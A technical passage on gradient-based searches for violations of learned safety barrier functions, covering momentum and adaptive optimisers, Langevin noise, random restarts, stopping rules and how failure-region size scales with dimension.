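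Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein published in 2020 as part of the AutoAttack package, adds a rule that checks progress at intervals. If the run has stalled, the rule halves η and continues from the best point so far. In the one-well example, this ends the loop at η = 0.012, because one halving gives a step of exactly 0.06, which lands on b. The rule also brings back a run that has overshot onto the plateau, much as a line search does, but only at the next check. A program that adds this rule to the velocity form should set v to zero whenever it returns to the best point, or the old velocity may move the run away again.

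Adam, the usual optimiser for training neural networks, rescales each coordinate separately. It keeps the running average v of the gradients and a running average s of their squares, and steps by ηv/(√s + δ), where the small constant δ prevents division by zero. If the gradient is constant, the step is about η in every coordinate. Long and colleagues point out that Adam becomes the sign step if both averages include only the latest gradient. Multiplying h by ten therefore leaves the path almost unchanged. The units of the state still matter, as they do for sign steps.

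The average of squares also makes the step size depend on slopes from much earlier in the run. If a run of 200 steps spends its first ten on a slope of 10 and the rest on a slope of 0.1, the root of the mean square ends at about 2.2, so each of the last steps is less than 5% of η. The reverse case is worse for a barrier search. If a coordinate has almost no slope for 99 steps and then meets a steep one, the root of the mean square is a tenth of the new gradient, and without gradient smoothing the step is 10η. This happens where a nearly flat stretch ends at a narrow well. Replacing η by η/√t at step t removes the factor of ten at t = 100.

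Sheatsley and colleagues compared such choices by splitting known attacks into interchangeable parts and recombining them into 576 attacks. The four optimiser options included plain steps, Adam and Auto-PGD's rule. Over seven datasets, the ranking depended on the data, the attacker's limits, whether the network had been trained to resist attacks, and the other parts in the combination. No single optimiser is therefore a safe choice for an untested barrier, and it makes sense to divide a large budget between two or three.

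### What the convergence theorems cover

In theory, the advantage of momentum is clearest on a smooth bowl that is much steeper in one direction than in another. For a bowl with largest curvature L and smallest curvature μ, Long and colleagues cite the constant discount β = ((√L − √μ)/(√L + √μ))². With L = 100 and μ = 1, this gives β ≈ 0.67. Each step then multiplies the distance to the minimum by about 9/11, compared with 99/101 for plain descent at its best step size. Reducing the distance a thousandfold takes roughly 35 steps with momentum and 345 without. However, a tester rarely knows L and μ, and the margin of a learned barrier is not a bowl.

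For convex functions in general, those whose graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points, the theory does not match practice well. Long and colleagues describe one group of proofs that needs β to fall towards zero and another that needs it to rise towards one, while practitioners keep it at 0.9. Sign steps add a separate difficulty, since they can fail even on a convex function. Consider

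m(x) = |x₁ − x₂| + 0.5|x₁ + x₂| − 0.5,

which has its minimum of −0.5 at the origin. Away from the line x₁ = x₂, the larger first term decides the signs of both slopes while x₁ + x₂ is not zero, and they are opposite. Every sign step thus raises one coordinate and lowers the other by the same amount, and x₁ + x₂ never changes. From (1, 0.5) the margin cannot fall below 0.25, unless a step happens to land exactly on the line. Momentum would free this particular run, because the alternating parts cancel in v, but Long and colleagues report that nobody had a convergence analysis of MI-FGSM.

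Their own method replaces the sign with scaling by past squared gradients and computes a new β at each step from the sizes of the last two gradients. For a convex function with bounded gradients on a box, they prove that the gaps between the values along the run and the minimum sum to at most a constant times √T after T steps, so the average gap is at most a constant times 1/√T. The best point that a search stores is at least as good as the average, so the same bound applies to it. Halving the guaranteed gap takes four times as many steps.

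The formula for β contains the factor λ^((t−1)/2), with λ below 1, so momentum eventually fades out if the gradients are bounded, although β need not fall at every step. The bound also contains 1/(1 − λ)², which is a million at λ = 0.999, where the fading is slow enough to keep momentum useful. The theorem describes behaviour over very long runs and gives almost no information about the first 200 steps.

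AdaMI, the method of Tao and colleagues, divides the velocity by the square root of a running average of the velocity's squares, where Adam uses the squares of the gradients. Tao and colleagues maximise a loss, so their theorem requires a concave function. It also requires a discount that shrinks geometrically, as μλ^(t−1), and its guarantee applies to the average of all points in the run. With λ = 0.999, the value used in their experiments, the discount falls by less than 1% over ten steps and by 18% over 200. In the test against three known networks, AdaMI reached 98.2%, 96.6% and 96.2%, slightly above MI-FGSM.

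A learned barrier does not satisfy the main assumption of either theorem. In a convex function, any point with zero gradient is a global minimum, but in the one-well example the gradient is also zero on the plateau, where the function takes its highest value. Averaging fails as well, since the midpoint between violations in two separate wells may not be a violation. Tao and colleagues justify concavity by the small size of the domain, a box of barely visible changes around one image. That argument is one of convenience even for images, and it does not apply to a barrier whose domain is the whole operating range of a machine. Without convexity, standard results for smooth functions guarantee only that the gradient becomes small somewhere along the run, which can happen in a harmless dip as well as at a violation.

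### One published setting

With so little theory to guide them, testers choose their settings by experience. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) report a full set of settings in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*. They tested image classifiers that can refuse to answer, and searched for altered images that the classifier would wrongly refuse, or accept and misclassify.

| Setting | Value |
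|---|---|
| Momentum β | 0.9 |
| Steps per run | 200 |
| Starting points | 5 random, plus the unchanged image |
| Step sizes, handwritten digits | 0.1, 0.01 and 0.005 |
| Step sizes, colour images | 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001 |
| Result of a search | The point with the best objective value at any step |

Each random start is a Gaussian direction, scaled so that its largest coordinate reaches the limit ε and then multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. An attack counts as successful if it succeeds with any of the three step sizes. One objective on one image therefore takes 3 × 6 × 200 = 3,600 gradient steps, and the search for misclassified images repeats this for each of the nine wrong classes.

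Using a spread of step sizes protects against overshoot from momentum. For the digits, each pixel value may change by up to 0.3 in either direction, a range of 0.6. If a coordinate's gradient is scaled to size 1, the step once momentum has fully built up is 1.0 with the largest η, which is wider than the entire range, and 0.05 with the smallest.

Chen and colleagues found that one earlier defence was less robust than it had appeared under the attack in its original paper. They changed both the objective and the search, so this result is not evidence for momentum in particular. For a barrier, the values in the table are a reasonable starting point once every state variable has been scaled to a common range.

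### Noise during the run

In the setting of Chen and colleagues, chance enters only through the starting point. Sheatsley and colleagues observe that projected gradient attacks perturb the input once, at the beginning, although they could do so at every step. A search that does so uses the update

x ← Π(x − ηv + σξ),

where ξ is a fresh vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers at each step and σ sets their size.

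The simplest case where noise helps is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the margin still falls in some direction. For example, m(x) = 1 + (x₁² − x₂²)/2 has a saddle at the origin. A run that starts exactly on the line x₂ = 0 converges to the origin, with or without momentum. Noise can move the run off this line, and each step without momentum then multiplies the displacement in x₂ by 1 + η. With η = 0.1, a displacement of 0.001 takes 73 steps to reach 1 without momentum and 27 with β = 0.9, so momentum speeds up the escape that noise starts. The benefit of noise is modest in practice because a random start almost never lies exactly on such a line. Noise mainly saves time for runs that pass very close to a saddle.

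A dip is harder to leave, because the run has to climb. How often it does so depends on the balance between noise and slope, and there is a standard way to set that balance. Take β = 0 and

σ = √(2ητ),

where τ is called the temperature. With this choice, known as Langevin dynamics, a long run with small steps visits each point x with a frequency proportional to exp(−m(x)/τ). Low margins get the most visits, and a lower τ concentrates the visits more strongly.

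The formula can be derived for the quadratic m(x) = ax²/2. Each step maps x to (1 − ηa)x + σξ, so the variance of x settles at σ²/(2ηa − η²a²), which is close to σ²/(2ηa) for small η. The density proportional to exp(−ax²/(2τ)) has variance τ/a, which equals σ²/(2ηa) if σ² = 2ητ. At ηa = 0.1, the neglected η²a² term makes the variance of x about 5% larger than τ/a.

Adding momentum without changing the noise scale σ lowers the effective temperature of the search, because momentum multiplies the drift by 1/(1 − β) but leaves the noise unchanged. At β = 0.9 and with small steps, the search behaves as if the temperature τ were a tenth of its nominal value. To restore the nominal temperature, σ would have to be about 3.2 times as large.

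To leave a dip, a run must reach the lowest point of its rim. If that point is higher than the bottom by Δ, the run visits it less often than the bottom by a factor of exp(−Δ/τ), so the typical escape time grows like exp(Δ/τ), up to a constant that depends on the step size and the shape of the dip. For a dip of depth Δ = 0.1, the exponential is about 150 at τ = 0.02 and about 22,000 at τ = 0.01. A run of a few hundred steps can therefore escape this dip at τ = 0.02 but almost never at τ = 0.01.

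Raising the temperature τ shortens the time needed to escape a local minimum, but it also makes the run leave minima it was meant to find. The temperature can start high and fall during the run, though a tester who does not know how deep the minima are has little basis for choosing the schedule. Storing the best point keeps any violation the run has already visited from being lost.

On a plateau, noise turns the run into a random walk. With η = 0.001 and τ = 0.02, σ is about 0.006, and 200 steps typically move each coordinate about 0.09 from its starting value. In a box two units wide, this explores only the area around the starting point, so noise is a poor substitute for a random restart.

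### Luo and Ma's search at a fixed temperature

Luo and Ma use a Langevin search to find violations while they train a barrier. Five learned models each predict the system's next state. The margin m(x) is the lowest value of h among the five predictions, so it is negative if any predicted state is outside the safe set. The search samples states inside the safe set with a weight proportional to exp(−30m(x)). Luo and Ma call the multiplier 30 a temperature, but it is the inverse of the usual temperature τ, so a larger multiplier makes the search colder. Here τ is 1/30, or about 0.033.

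To remove the error that comes from steps of finite size, they use the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. It treats each noisy gradient step as a proposal. Let p(x) be the weight of the current point, x′ the proposed point, and q(x′|x) the probability density of proposing x′ from x. The program moves to x′ with probability

min(1, p(x′)q(x|x′) / (p(x)q(x′|x)))

and otherwise stays where it is. Proposals towards lower margins mostly pass, and steps uphill pass only sometimes. Luo and Ma tune the step size until the program accepts about 60% of proposals. A state outside the safe set carries a penalty of 1,000 in the exponent, so the program in effect never accepts one. If a candidate is outside anyway, as it can be after a change in h, gradient descent brings it back.

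The program keeps 10,000 candidates from one training update to the next. One update changes h only slightly, so a state that was nearly the worst is a good starting point for the next search. Luo and Ma chose this noisy search over plain descent because many descent runs tend to end at the same point, whereas the noise keeps the candidates spread over several bad regions. They report no measurements comparing the two, and their test systems have only two to four state variables.

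The temperature τ limits how far a single candidate can move. In their construction h never exceeds 1, and a rise of Δ = 1/3 in the margin already makes Δ/τ equal to 10. Most candidates will therefore stay in their current local minimum, and the search covers the domain mainly by using many candidates.

Two errors in the printed formulas matter to anyone reproducing the method. The printed penalty of 1,000 applies to states inside the safe set, although the text explains that the algorithm is meant to reject states outside it. The pseudocode also reverses the acceptance test by accepting a proposal when a random number between 0 and 1 is at least as large as the acceptance probability. Implemented literally, it would reject every proposal whose acceptance probability is 1, including most of the clear improvements.

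## Random restarts and what independence guarantees

Whether a single run succeeds depends mostly on where it starts. A restart repeats the same search from a new random starting point. The certainty gained from restarts depends on the chance that one run succeeds, and is simple to calculate.

### The chance that every run misses

Let p be the hit probability, the chance that one run from a random start finds a violation. The run misses with probability 1 − p. If K runs are independent, the probability that all of them miss is the product of the separate probabilities,

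(1 − p)^K.

The curve e^(−p) never falls below its tangent line 1 − p, so this product is at most e^(−Kp). To bring the chance of a miss down to a chosen δ, take logarithms of (1 − p)^K ≤ δ and divide by ln(1 − p). That number is negative, so the inequality turns round:

K ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

The simpler rule K ≥ ln(1/δ)/p is also sufficient but requires slightly more runs. On average, the first success comes on run 1/p. *The Double Entropy Fit Index (DEFI)* (Lawrence and Otero-León, 2026) proves the same bound for restarts of a clustering program.

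In two dimensions, the box of the one-well example has area 4 and the well has area 0.0314. With a step size of at most 0.01 and enough steps, every start inside the well leads to a violation, so each restart succeeds with probability p = 0.00785. A 95% chance of at least one success takes 380 restarts, and the first success comes on average at restart 127. With a step size above 0.015, only starts that already violate the condition succeed, so p falls to 0.00196 and a 95% chance takes 1,525 restarts.

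Žilinskas, Gillard and colleagues (2021), in *Multistart with early termination of descents*, tabulate the formula for a wide range of hit probabilities.

| Hit probability p | Restarts for 95% | Restarts for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.00001 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

They see very little hope of finding a minimum whose basin of attraction fills less than 0.00001 of the domain. That limit may be too pessimistic for a small barrier network. At 200 steps per run, the last row comes to about 60 million gradients, a large but not unreasonable computation. However, each tenfold decrease in p requires ten times as many runs, and p tends to fall steeply as the number of state variables grows.

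The runs can use different settings. If run j has hit probability p_j, the chance that all runs miss is the product of the terms 1 − p_j, which is at most exp(−Σ p_j). In the two-dimensional example, the chance that all 380 runs miss is 5% with η = 0.005, 47% with η = 0.02, and 15% if the runs are split equally between the two. A tester who does not know which step size is right may well prefer the split as a hedge against choosing the wrong one.

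If the barrier has several failure regions, p is the total probability of reaching any of them. Repairing every failure requires finding them all, which is harder than finding one. *Avoiding Redundant Restarts in Multimodal Global Optimization* (de Nobel, Vermetten and colleagues, 2024) compares this task to collecting a full set of coupons. If every run ends in one of q equally likely minima, reaching all of them takes q(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/q) runs on average, or about 29 for ten minima. The average is higher if some minima are more likely to be reached than others.

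### Convergence without a deadline

A stronger-sounding result holds when the restarts go on forever. In *Decentralized Bi-Level Optimization for Cooperative Orbital Transportation of a Rigid Payload*, Sikka, Ravuri and colleagues (2026) use projected gradient descent with random restarts to plan how a swarm of small spacecraft should push a load. They prove that the lowest cost found in the first n restarts converges with probability 1 to L, the lowest level that runs approach with positive probability.

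For any ε > 0, a run ends at or below L + ε with some probability p_ε > 0. The chance that n independent runs all end above L + ε is (1 − p_ε)^n, which goes to zero as n grows. By the definition of L, runs end below it with probability zero. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the best value converges to L with probability one.

L is the true minimum only if random starts have a positive probability of landing in the true minimum's basin and the projection has a positive probability of succeeding there. Sikka and colleagues found that the second condition can fail. As they narrowed the range of directions in which each craft could push, their projection accepted fewer random starts, and below about 2.5 degrees it could reject all of them in some scenarios. The method then converges to the best plan that the projection can reach, and a better one may exist.

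For a barrier on a box with a continuous margin and uniform starts, the probability p that a single restart finds a violation is positive whenever a violation exists. If the margin is negative at one point, it is also negative throughout a small neighbourhood of that point. This neighbourhood has positive volume, so a start lands in it with positive probability, and the program evaluates every starting point before moving it. Infinitely many independent restarts therefore find a violation with probability 1, as does random sampling with no gradient steps.

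Almost-sure convergence gives little practical assurance because it doesn't limit how many runs a search may need. If each independent run succeeds with probability p = 10^−12, the theorem still holds, but a 95% chance of success takes about three trillion runs, or 95 years at a thousand runs per second.

### What makes two runs independent

The product formula requires the outcomes of different runs to be independent, given the barrier. De Amorim (2026), in *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++*, proves this for k-means++, an algorithm that sorts data into groups and whose result depends on randomly chosen initial centres. Each run draws its centres independently from the same distribution and then applies the same fixed calculation, so the results are also independent. The proof also applies to a barrier search if the "draw" includes the starting point and all the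 noise that the run will use.

The barrier must therefore stay fixed during the K runs. Luo and Ma's search keeps its candidate points while the weights change between updates, so by design it does not meet this requirement. Each run also needs its own starting point, fresh noise and a reset optimizer state, including the velocity and any running averages that Adam keeps.

Restarts usually lose their independence through simple mistakes. If eight machines start with the same random seed, they all perform the same runs, so 400 runs count as only 50. Sikka and colleagues give each spacecraft its own seeds for this reason. Their first run starts from a plan that a separate solver computes, and they point out that solving for that plan again does not count as a restart, since the result is always the same.

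The theorem assumes that all starts come from one fixed distribution, but their own program scales each new random draw to the size of the best plan so far, so the distribution shifts as the search improves. The probability that all K runs miss is still at most (1 − p)^K under a weaker condition, which allows the runs to influence each other but requires each run to have a chance of at least p of succeeding after any sequence of earlier misses. This works because the probability that all K runs miss equals the product of each run's probability of missing given that all earlier runs missed.

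Independence thus depends mostly on careful programming. The difficulty is that the formula requires p, which a tester does not know.

### What a clean search says about p

Suppose that a tester runs K restarts and none finds a violation. This is a clean search. Its probability is (1 − p)^K, so a large p would make the result surprising. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean search would have a probability of exactly 5%:

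p = 1 − 0.05^(1/K) ≈ 3/K.

The 3 in 3/K comes from ln 20 = 2.996. After 500 clean runs, the bound is 0.6%. The 95% refers to the procedure. If the true p lies above 3/K, a tester will see a clean search less than once in twenty attempts. The 95% is not the probability that p lies below the bound, because that claim would require some prior idea of which values of p are likely.

The bound applies to p, the chance that one restart of this particular search finds a violation. It cannot rule out that a violation exists, and a weak search gets the same bound as a strong one after equally many failed restarts. In the two-dimensional example with η = 0.02, 500 restarts find no violation 37% of the time. The tester can then correctly state that p is below 0.6%, since its true value is 0.196%. The barrier still has a point with a margin of −0.5, and a smaller step would have quadrupled each restart's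 chance of finding it.

With uniform starts, the bound also limits the volume of the failure region. The program evaluates each start, so the violating share of the domain is at most p. But K random samples with no gradient steps would give the same limit, and a region with a small volume can still extend across the domain. For example, a sheet of violations 0.001 thick that crosses the whole box [−1, 1]^n fills only 0.05% of it, yet a moving system may run into it from almost anywhere. If the starts come from another distribution, such as states recorded during normal operation, the bound doesn't limit the volume.

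### Why an average hit probability misleads

The formula can give a far too optimistic result when a team that trains many barriers estimates p from experience. The team might search a set of barriers with known violations, record how often a run succeeds, and put the average into the formula.

Take a population in which every barrier has a violation. For half of them p is 0.02. For the other half it is zero, for example because the violations lie where the starts and the runs never go. The average is 0.01, and with 500 restarts the formula gives a miss probability of 0.99^500 = 0.0066. The true figure comes from averaging the miss probabilities themselves:

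0.5 × 0.98^500 + 0.5 × 1 ≈ 0.50.

The search misses half the time, about 76 times as often as the team expects. Adding restarts hardly helps, because 500 already find nearly everything in the first group and no number of restarts would find anything in the second.

The error always goes in the same direction because (1 − p)^K is convex in p, so its average is at least its value at the average p. The two are equal only when every barrier in the population has the same p. In the population considered here, a clean search mainly shows which group the tester's barrier belongs to. After 500 clean runs, the probability that it belongs to the second group is above 99.99%. A tester who didn't suspect this would read the same result as strong evidence of safety.

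### Rules for deciding when to stop

Since p is unknown, statisticians have tried to infer from the runs so far whether more are worthwhile. Žilinskas and colleagues trace much of this work to a 1981 paper by Zieliński. If a function has a known number of minima, the counts of runs ending in each follow a multinomial distribution, like the counts of each face in repeated rolls of a loaded die, and textbook methods can estimate the probability of reaching each minimum. In practice the number of minima is unknown, so a tester needs either an upper limit on it or a Bayesian prior, which states how plausible each possibility is before the first run.

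Boender and Rinnooy Kan published a simple Bayesian result in 1987. It treats every number of minima as equally likely beforehand, and likewise every division of the domain among them. If K runs have ended in w different minima, the expected share of the domain that belongs to unseen basins is

w(w + 1) / (K(K − 1)).

In *Sequential stopping rules for the multistart algorithm in global optimisation*, Betrò and Schoen (1987) put the prior on the values the runs return instead of on the basins. Their k-step look-ahead rules compare stopping immediately with making up to k more runs.

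The first prior can easily be wrong for a barrier search. In the three-dimensional version of the one-well example, the well fills 0.052% of the box, and 500 restarts miss it 77% of the time. When they do, every restart returns 0.5. A program that groups results by value then counts one minimum, and the formula gives an unseen share of 0.0008%, which is 65 times too small. Under this prior, a tiny basin beside a huge one is unlikely, but that arrangement may be typical of a well-trained barrier.

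I. J. Good developed Good–Turing estimation from an idea of Alan Turing's. It estimates, without a prior, how likely the next draw from an unknown population is to be something new. Many results that have occurred only once suggest that others haven't been found yet. If s results have occurred exactly once in r runs, the estimated probability that the next run gives an unseen result is s/r.

De Amorim builds a stopping rule for k-means++ from three quantities, each meant as an upper limit on the chance that another restart improves on the best result so far. The first is s/r. The second is 1/r, because, by symmetry, each of r independent runs is equally likely to be the single best. The third depends on how often runs have already returned the current best result. From the sixth restart onward, the rule stops as soon as the smallest of the three is at most ε/2, where ε is a chosen tolerance.

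He tested it on 34 data sets against three older rules. Hart's rule counts the earlier runs that came close to the best value. Ohsaki and Yamakawa's rule compares the hypothesis that the runs have found every minimum with the hypothesis that they missed one. Corominas's rule is the restart formula with p assumed to be 0.01. The gap in the table is the distance from the best value any method found, and the tolerance is 0.05.

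| Stopping rule | Median restarts | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hart | 7 | 0.061% |
| Good–Turing rule | 32 | 0.002% |
| Corominas | 299 | about zero |
| Ohsaki and Yamakawa | 1,000 (De Amorim's cap) | about zero |

The Good–Turing rule is a sensible compromise for clustering, since a user loses almost nothing by accepting a grouping 0.002% worse than the best. But in a barrier search, one rare result with a negative margin matters more than any number of ordinary ones.

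On the plateau in two dimensions, six starts outside the well all return 0.5. No result has occurred only once, so s/r is zero and the rule stops, even though six restarts miss the well with probability 95%. Even when results vary, the limit 1/r reaches 0.025 at r = 40, so with ε = 0.05 the rule allows at most 40 restarts, which miss the well with probability 73%.

The limit 1/r holds on average over everything the earlier runs might have returned, but it doesn't apply to the particular history a tester has seen. After 500 clean runs in the two-dimensional example, run 501 still has a 0.785% chance of finding the well, about four times 1/501. The limit still holds on average because 500 clean runs are rare in that example.

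The limit based on repeats of the best result is weaker still. De Amorim calls it an approximation because the program selects the best result from the same runs it uses to measure how often that result occurs. The limit's derivation also treats two runs that reach the current best as tied for the lowest value, which is true only if no other run lands lower, and that is still in question.

Distinct results are also harder to count in a barrier search than in k-means++. A data set allows only finitely many groupings, so k-means++ often returns exactly the same value twice. The final margins of a barrier search usually differ in some decimal place, so s depends on how the tester rounds them. Without rounding, every result is new and s/r stays at 1, while coarse rounding may group a shallow violation with harmless points near zero.

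Corominas's approach suits a barrier better than the adaptive rules do. The tester chooses the smallest hit probability that the search should detect and the acceptable chance of missing it, calculates K, and completes all K runs. The tester can then state, for example, that 299 runs would have had a 95% chance of finding any violation with p of at least 0.01. This guarantee doesn't cover smaller values of p.

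### Longer runs or more of them

A fixed budget of B gradient steps allows K = B/T runs of T steps each. The hit probability depends on the length of a run, so write it as p(T). All runs miss with probability

(1 − p(T))^(B/T) ≈ e^(−B·p(T)/T).

The best run length T is the one with the highest hit probability per step, p(T)/T. Suppose that runs of 50 steps succeed with probability 0.01 and runs of 200 steps with probability 0.02. With 20,000 steps in total, the chance that every run fails is 1.8% for 400 short runs and 13% for 100 long runs. Quadrupling the length helps only if it more than quadruples the chance of success.

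At 200 steps per run, the 380 restarts in the two-dimensional example take about 76,000 steps. Stopping each run when its gradient is zero would avoid nearly all of these steps.

Runs can also be too short, because p(T) may be almost zero until a run is long enough to cross a gentle slope. Liang and colleagues found that the useful length varied widely between images, so no single T is likely to suit every region of a barrier. A tester can start with a few hundred long runs and note when each one last improved. The tester can then choose a length that suits the basins the runs commonly reach, though a rare basin may need a different one.

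### Where the runs begin

Uniform starts are a default, but any distribution the tester fixes in advance also gives independent runs, and the formula then applies with a different p. If violations are more likely near the boundary of the safe set, it makes sense to start more runs there. A mixture protects against a wrong guess. If half the starts are uniform and half come from near the boundary, p is at least half its uniform value, so the number of restarts needed for a given confidence roughly doubles at worst.

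Uniform draws also leave gaps and form clusters by chance. One remedy is to divide the box into K cells of equal volume and draw one start at random in each. Let p_k be the hit probability from a start in cell k. The average of the p_k is p, and a product of numbers with a given average is largest when they are all equal. The chance that every run misses is the product of the terms 1 − p_k, so it is at most (1 − p)^K, the chance with K independent uniform draws, whatever the shape of the basin.

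Spreading the starts across the box can make a miss much less likely. Suppose the two-dimensional box is divided into 400 square cells, with one random start in each, and b lies at a corner where four cells meet. Each of the four starts around b has a 78.5% chance of landing in the well, so all four miss with probability 0.2%, compared with 4.3% for 400 independent starts. A regular 15 × 15 grid would even be certain to find this well, but choosing its spacing requires knowing the well's radius beforehand, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with dimension.

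Starting points that are far apart may still produce similar network outputs. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, observed that random changes to an image often leave a classifier's outputs almost the same. To fix this, they choose a random direction in the space of outputs, which has one number per class, and take two gradient steps that push the outputs in that direction. The ordinary search then starts from the resulting image. On one image classifier, this raised the average distance between the outputs of two starts from 0.38 to 6.41.

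Each restart draws a new direction in output space, so the runs remain independent. However, a single barrier function has only one output, so the only directions are up and down. Drawing directions this way could work with several barriers at once, or with the activations of a hidden layer in place of the outputs, but the evidence from classifiers does not show whether it would.

### Skipping basins that earlier runs have found

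Independent runs can end at the same minimum. In one illustration by de Nobel and colleagues, on a function with four minima, eight of twelve restarts ended at a minimum that an earlier run had reached. If a program could detect such runs early, it could stop them and use the remaining steps to search elsewhere.

Žilinskas and colleagues compare how points move to detect when a new run is repeating an earlier one. On a bowl-shaped quadratic function, two points always get closer together if each takes one sufficiently small gradient step. Their program lets each new run take a few steps, then tests whether it is closing in on the stored points of an earlier run in this way. If it is, the program assumes that both runs are in the same bowl and stops the new one.

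On test functions with 100 variables and ten minima, this reduced the average number of function evaluations from 1,581 to 434. Each basin in these functions was exactly quadratic, which suited the method perfectly. On a second family, built from smooth wells in 50 dimensions, the program assigned at most 0.135% of the starts to the wrong basin, and none of these errors caused it to miss a minimum.

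A wrong decision matters most if it stops a run that was on its way to a violation. If such runs are stopped with probability κ, the hit probability drops from p to p(1 − κ). For p = 0.01 and κ = 0.1, the number of restarts needed for a 95% chance of at least one hit rises from 299 to 332, which is a small increase compared with the computation saved by stopping runs early. But κ can be close to 1 for a narrow well on the side of a broad harmless dip, because runs towards the well look like all the others until their last few steps. Žilinskas and colleagues also assume that the gradient is non-zero almost everywhere and that the basin of the best minimum is not very small, but both assumptions can be false for a barrier.

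De Nobel and colleagues instead prevent new runs from sampling near the points where earlier runs ended. They use CMA-ES, a gradient-free search that draws points from a normal distribution and adjusts the distribution based on the results. Larger forbidden zones led to fewer repeats. But the search did worse on some functions whose minima lie along an overall slope, because the best minimum was close to others and the zones kept runs away from it.

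*MSC-CMA-ES* (Nedanovski, Nenov and Pilev, 2026) combines spread-out starts with a record of the basins that earlier runs reached. The program evaluates an evenly spread sample, groups the points into approximate basins and starts one run in each. Once two runs have reached the same basin, it gets no more runs in that round. On functions with several deep, deceptive basins, the program reached 2.7 times as many of the target values as a standard restart scheme. On simpler functions it reached fewer than any competitor, and on another class its average error was more than six times that of the best competitor. The initial sample uses a fixed number of evaluations, which is worthwhile only if later restarts benefit from it.

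All these methods make a run depend on earlier ones, so the simple product no longer applies automatically. A tester can keep a guarantee by making every second run an ordinary independent restart. The chance of missing is then at most (1 − p)^(K/2), however the other runs are chosen.

### How much restarts have gained in tests

Most of the measurements again come from image classifiers. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) searched for harmful changes to individual images, using 100,000 random starts per image. The final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers.

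One interpretation is that the starts lead to many different endpoints of about the same quality, so a few restarts work as well as thousands and any other gradient search would probably do no better. Madry and colleagues leaned towards this view, though they acknowledged that isolated worse points might exist. A more cautious interpretation is that the result only limits how often a run reaches such a point. If none of 100,000 runs did, the 95% upper bound on the probability per run is 3 in 100,000. Concentrated results are themselves weak evidence that no worse point exists. In the one-well example in ten dimensions, 100,000 starts would almost certainly all return exactly 0.5 even though there is a violation.

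Later tests showed that restarts can matter a good deal. In a 2019 evaluation, more steps alone lowered a classifier's accuracy under attack only from 57.4% to 57.2%, while 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9%. In a 2026 evaluation, five restarts lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points.

Such figures average over images, each with its own hit probability p_i. The accuracy after K restarts is the average of (1 − p_i)^K over all images, with p_i set to 1 for images the classifier gets wrong before the attack. As K grows, images with a moderate p_i soon contribute little to the average, while those with a p_i near zero still count. The curve flattens whether these remaining images are safe or just hard for this search, so we can't tell which from a plateau.

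Choosing better starting points can help a search more than adding restarts. Tashiro and colleagues compared uniform starts with output-diversified starts, giving each search 20 restarts of 20 steps. On a classifier of small colour photographs, uniform starts reduced accuracy to 46.06% and output-diversified starts reduced it to 44.45%. Their paper cites an earlier, carefully tuned search that needed 180 restarts of 1,000 steps to reach 44.51%. That search took 450 times as many gradient steps, although it differed from theirs in more than its starts. On handwritten digits, output-diversified starts reduced accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points more than uniform starts.

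Outside image classification, Sikka and colleagues compared the best plan from a swarm of three to ten spacecraft, each running its own stream of restarts, with the best plan from a single craft given the same time. After ten seconds, the swarm's plans used 1.18 times as much fuel as a direct solver's on the tasks that both methods solved, and the single craft's plans used 1.20 times as much. After 600 seconds, the figures were 1.12 and 1.14. Running several times as many restarts thus saved fuel equal to about 2% of the direct solver's use, in a problem where most runs already ended at a usable plan.

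## Why narrow failure regions are missed

Volume explains why the hit probability p falls so steeply as the number of state variables grows. In n dimensions a ball of radius r has volume V_n r^n, where V_n is the volume of a ball of radius 1 (about 3.14 in two dimensions, 4.19 in three and 2.55 in ten). The box [−1, 1]^n has volume 2^n. A basin of attraction in the shape of such a ball therefore fills the share

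p = V_n (r/2)^n

of the box. In the one-well example r is 0.1, provided that the steps are short enough not to jump across the well.

| State variables n | Hit probability p | Restarts for 95% | Gain over random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0079 | 380 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.00052 | 5,720 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.000031 | 97,000 | 16 |
| 6 | 8.1 × 10^−8 | 37 million | 64 |
| 8 | 1.6 × 10^−10 | 19 billion | 256 |
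| 10 | 2.5 × 10^−13 | 12 trillion | 1,024 |

The last column compares the search with random sampling, which succeeds only if a sample lands in the failure region itself. That region has half the radius of the well, so gradient steps make the target 2^n times larger in n dimensions. At a million runs per second, the ten-dimensional search would take about 139 days with gradients and about 390 years with random sampling. Even with gradients, the search is impractical for most testers.

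With a budget of 3,000 restarts in ten dimensions, an ordinary search has a 95% chance of finding a well only if the well's radius is at least about 0.91, which is nearly the distance from the centre of the box to a face. Even a ball that touches every face fills only 0.25% of the box, because most of the volume lies towards the corners.

Few real failure regions are balls, though, and their shape strongly affects how many restarts are needed. Suppose a drone's barrier has ten state variables but fails only for certain combinations of tilt and tilt rate, whatever the other eight variables are. The basin is then a disc in those two coordinates and spans the full range of the other eight. It fills the same fraction of the box as the disc does of a square, so 380 restarts are enough. Failure regions are hard to find when many variables must take particular values at the same time.

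### Small regions are shallow or steep

A failure region can't be tiny, deep and gently sloped all at once. Suppose that the margin equals −d at some state, and that it changes by at most L per unit of distance. At a distance s from that state the margin is at most −d + Ls, which is negative as long as s < d/L. Every violation of depth d therefore has a ball of further violations around it, with radius d/L. In the one-well example d is 0.5 and L is 10, and d/L = 0.05 is exactly the radius of the failure region. (If the violation sits in a corner of the box, only a fraction 1/2^n of the ball is certain to lie inside the domain.)

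A limit on the slope thus gives a guarantee for plain random sampling. For a violation of depth 0.5 in four dimensions, away from the faces of the box, a 95% chance of hitting it takes at most 1.55 million samples when L = 10 and about 2,500 when L = 2. Adding gradient steps can't increase these numbers. Keeping a barrier's slope low during training therefore makes the barrier easier to test afterwards.

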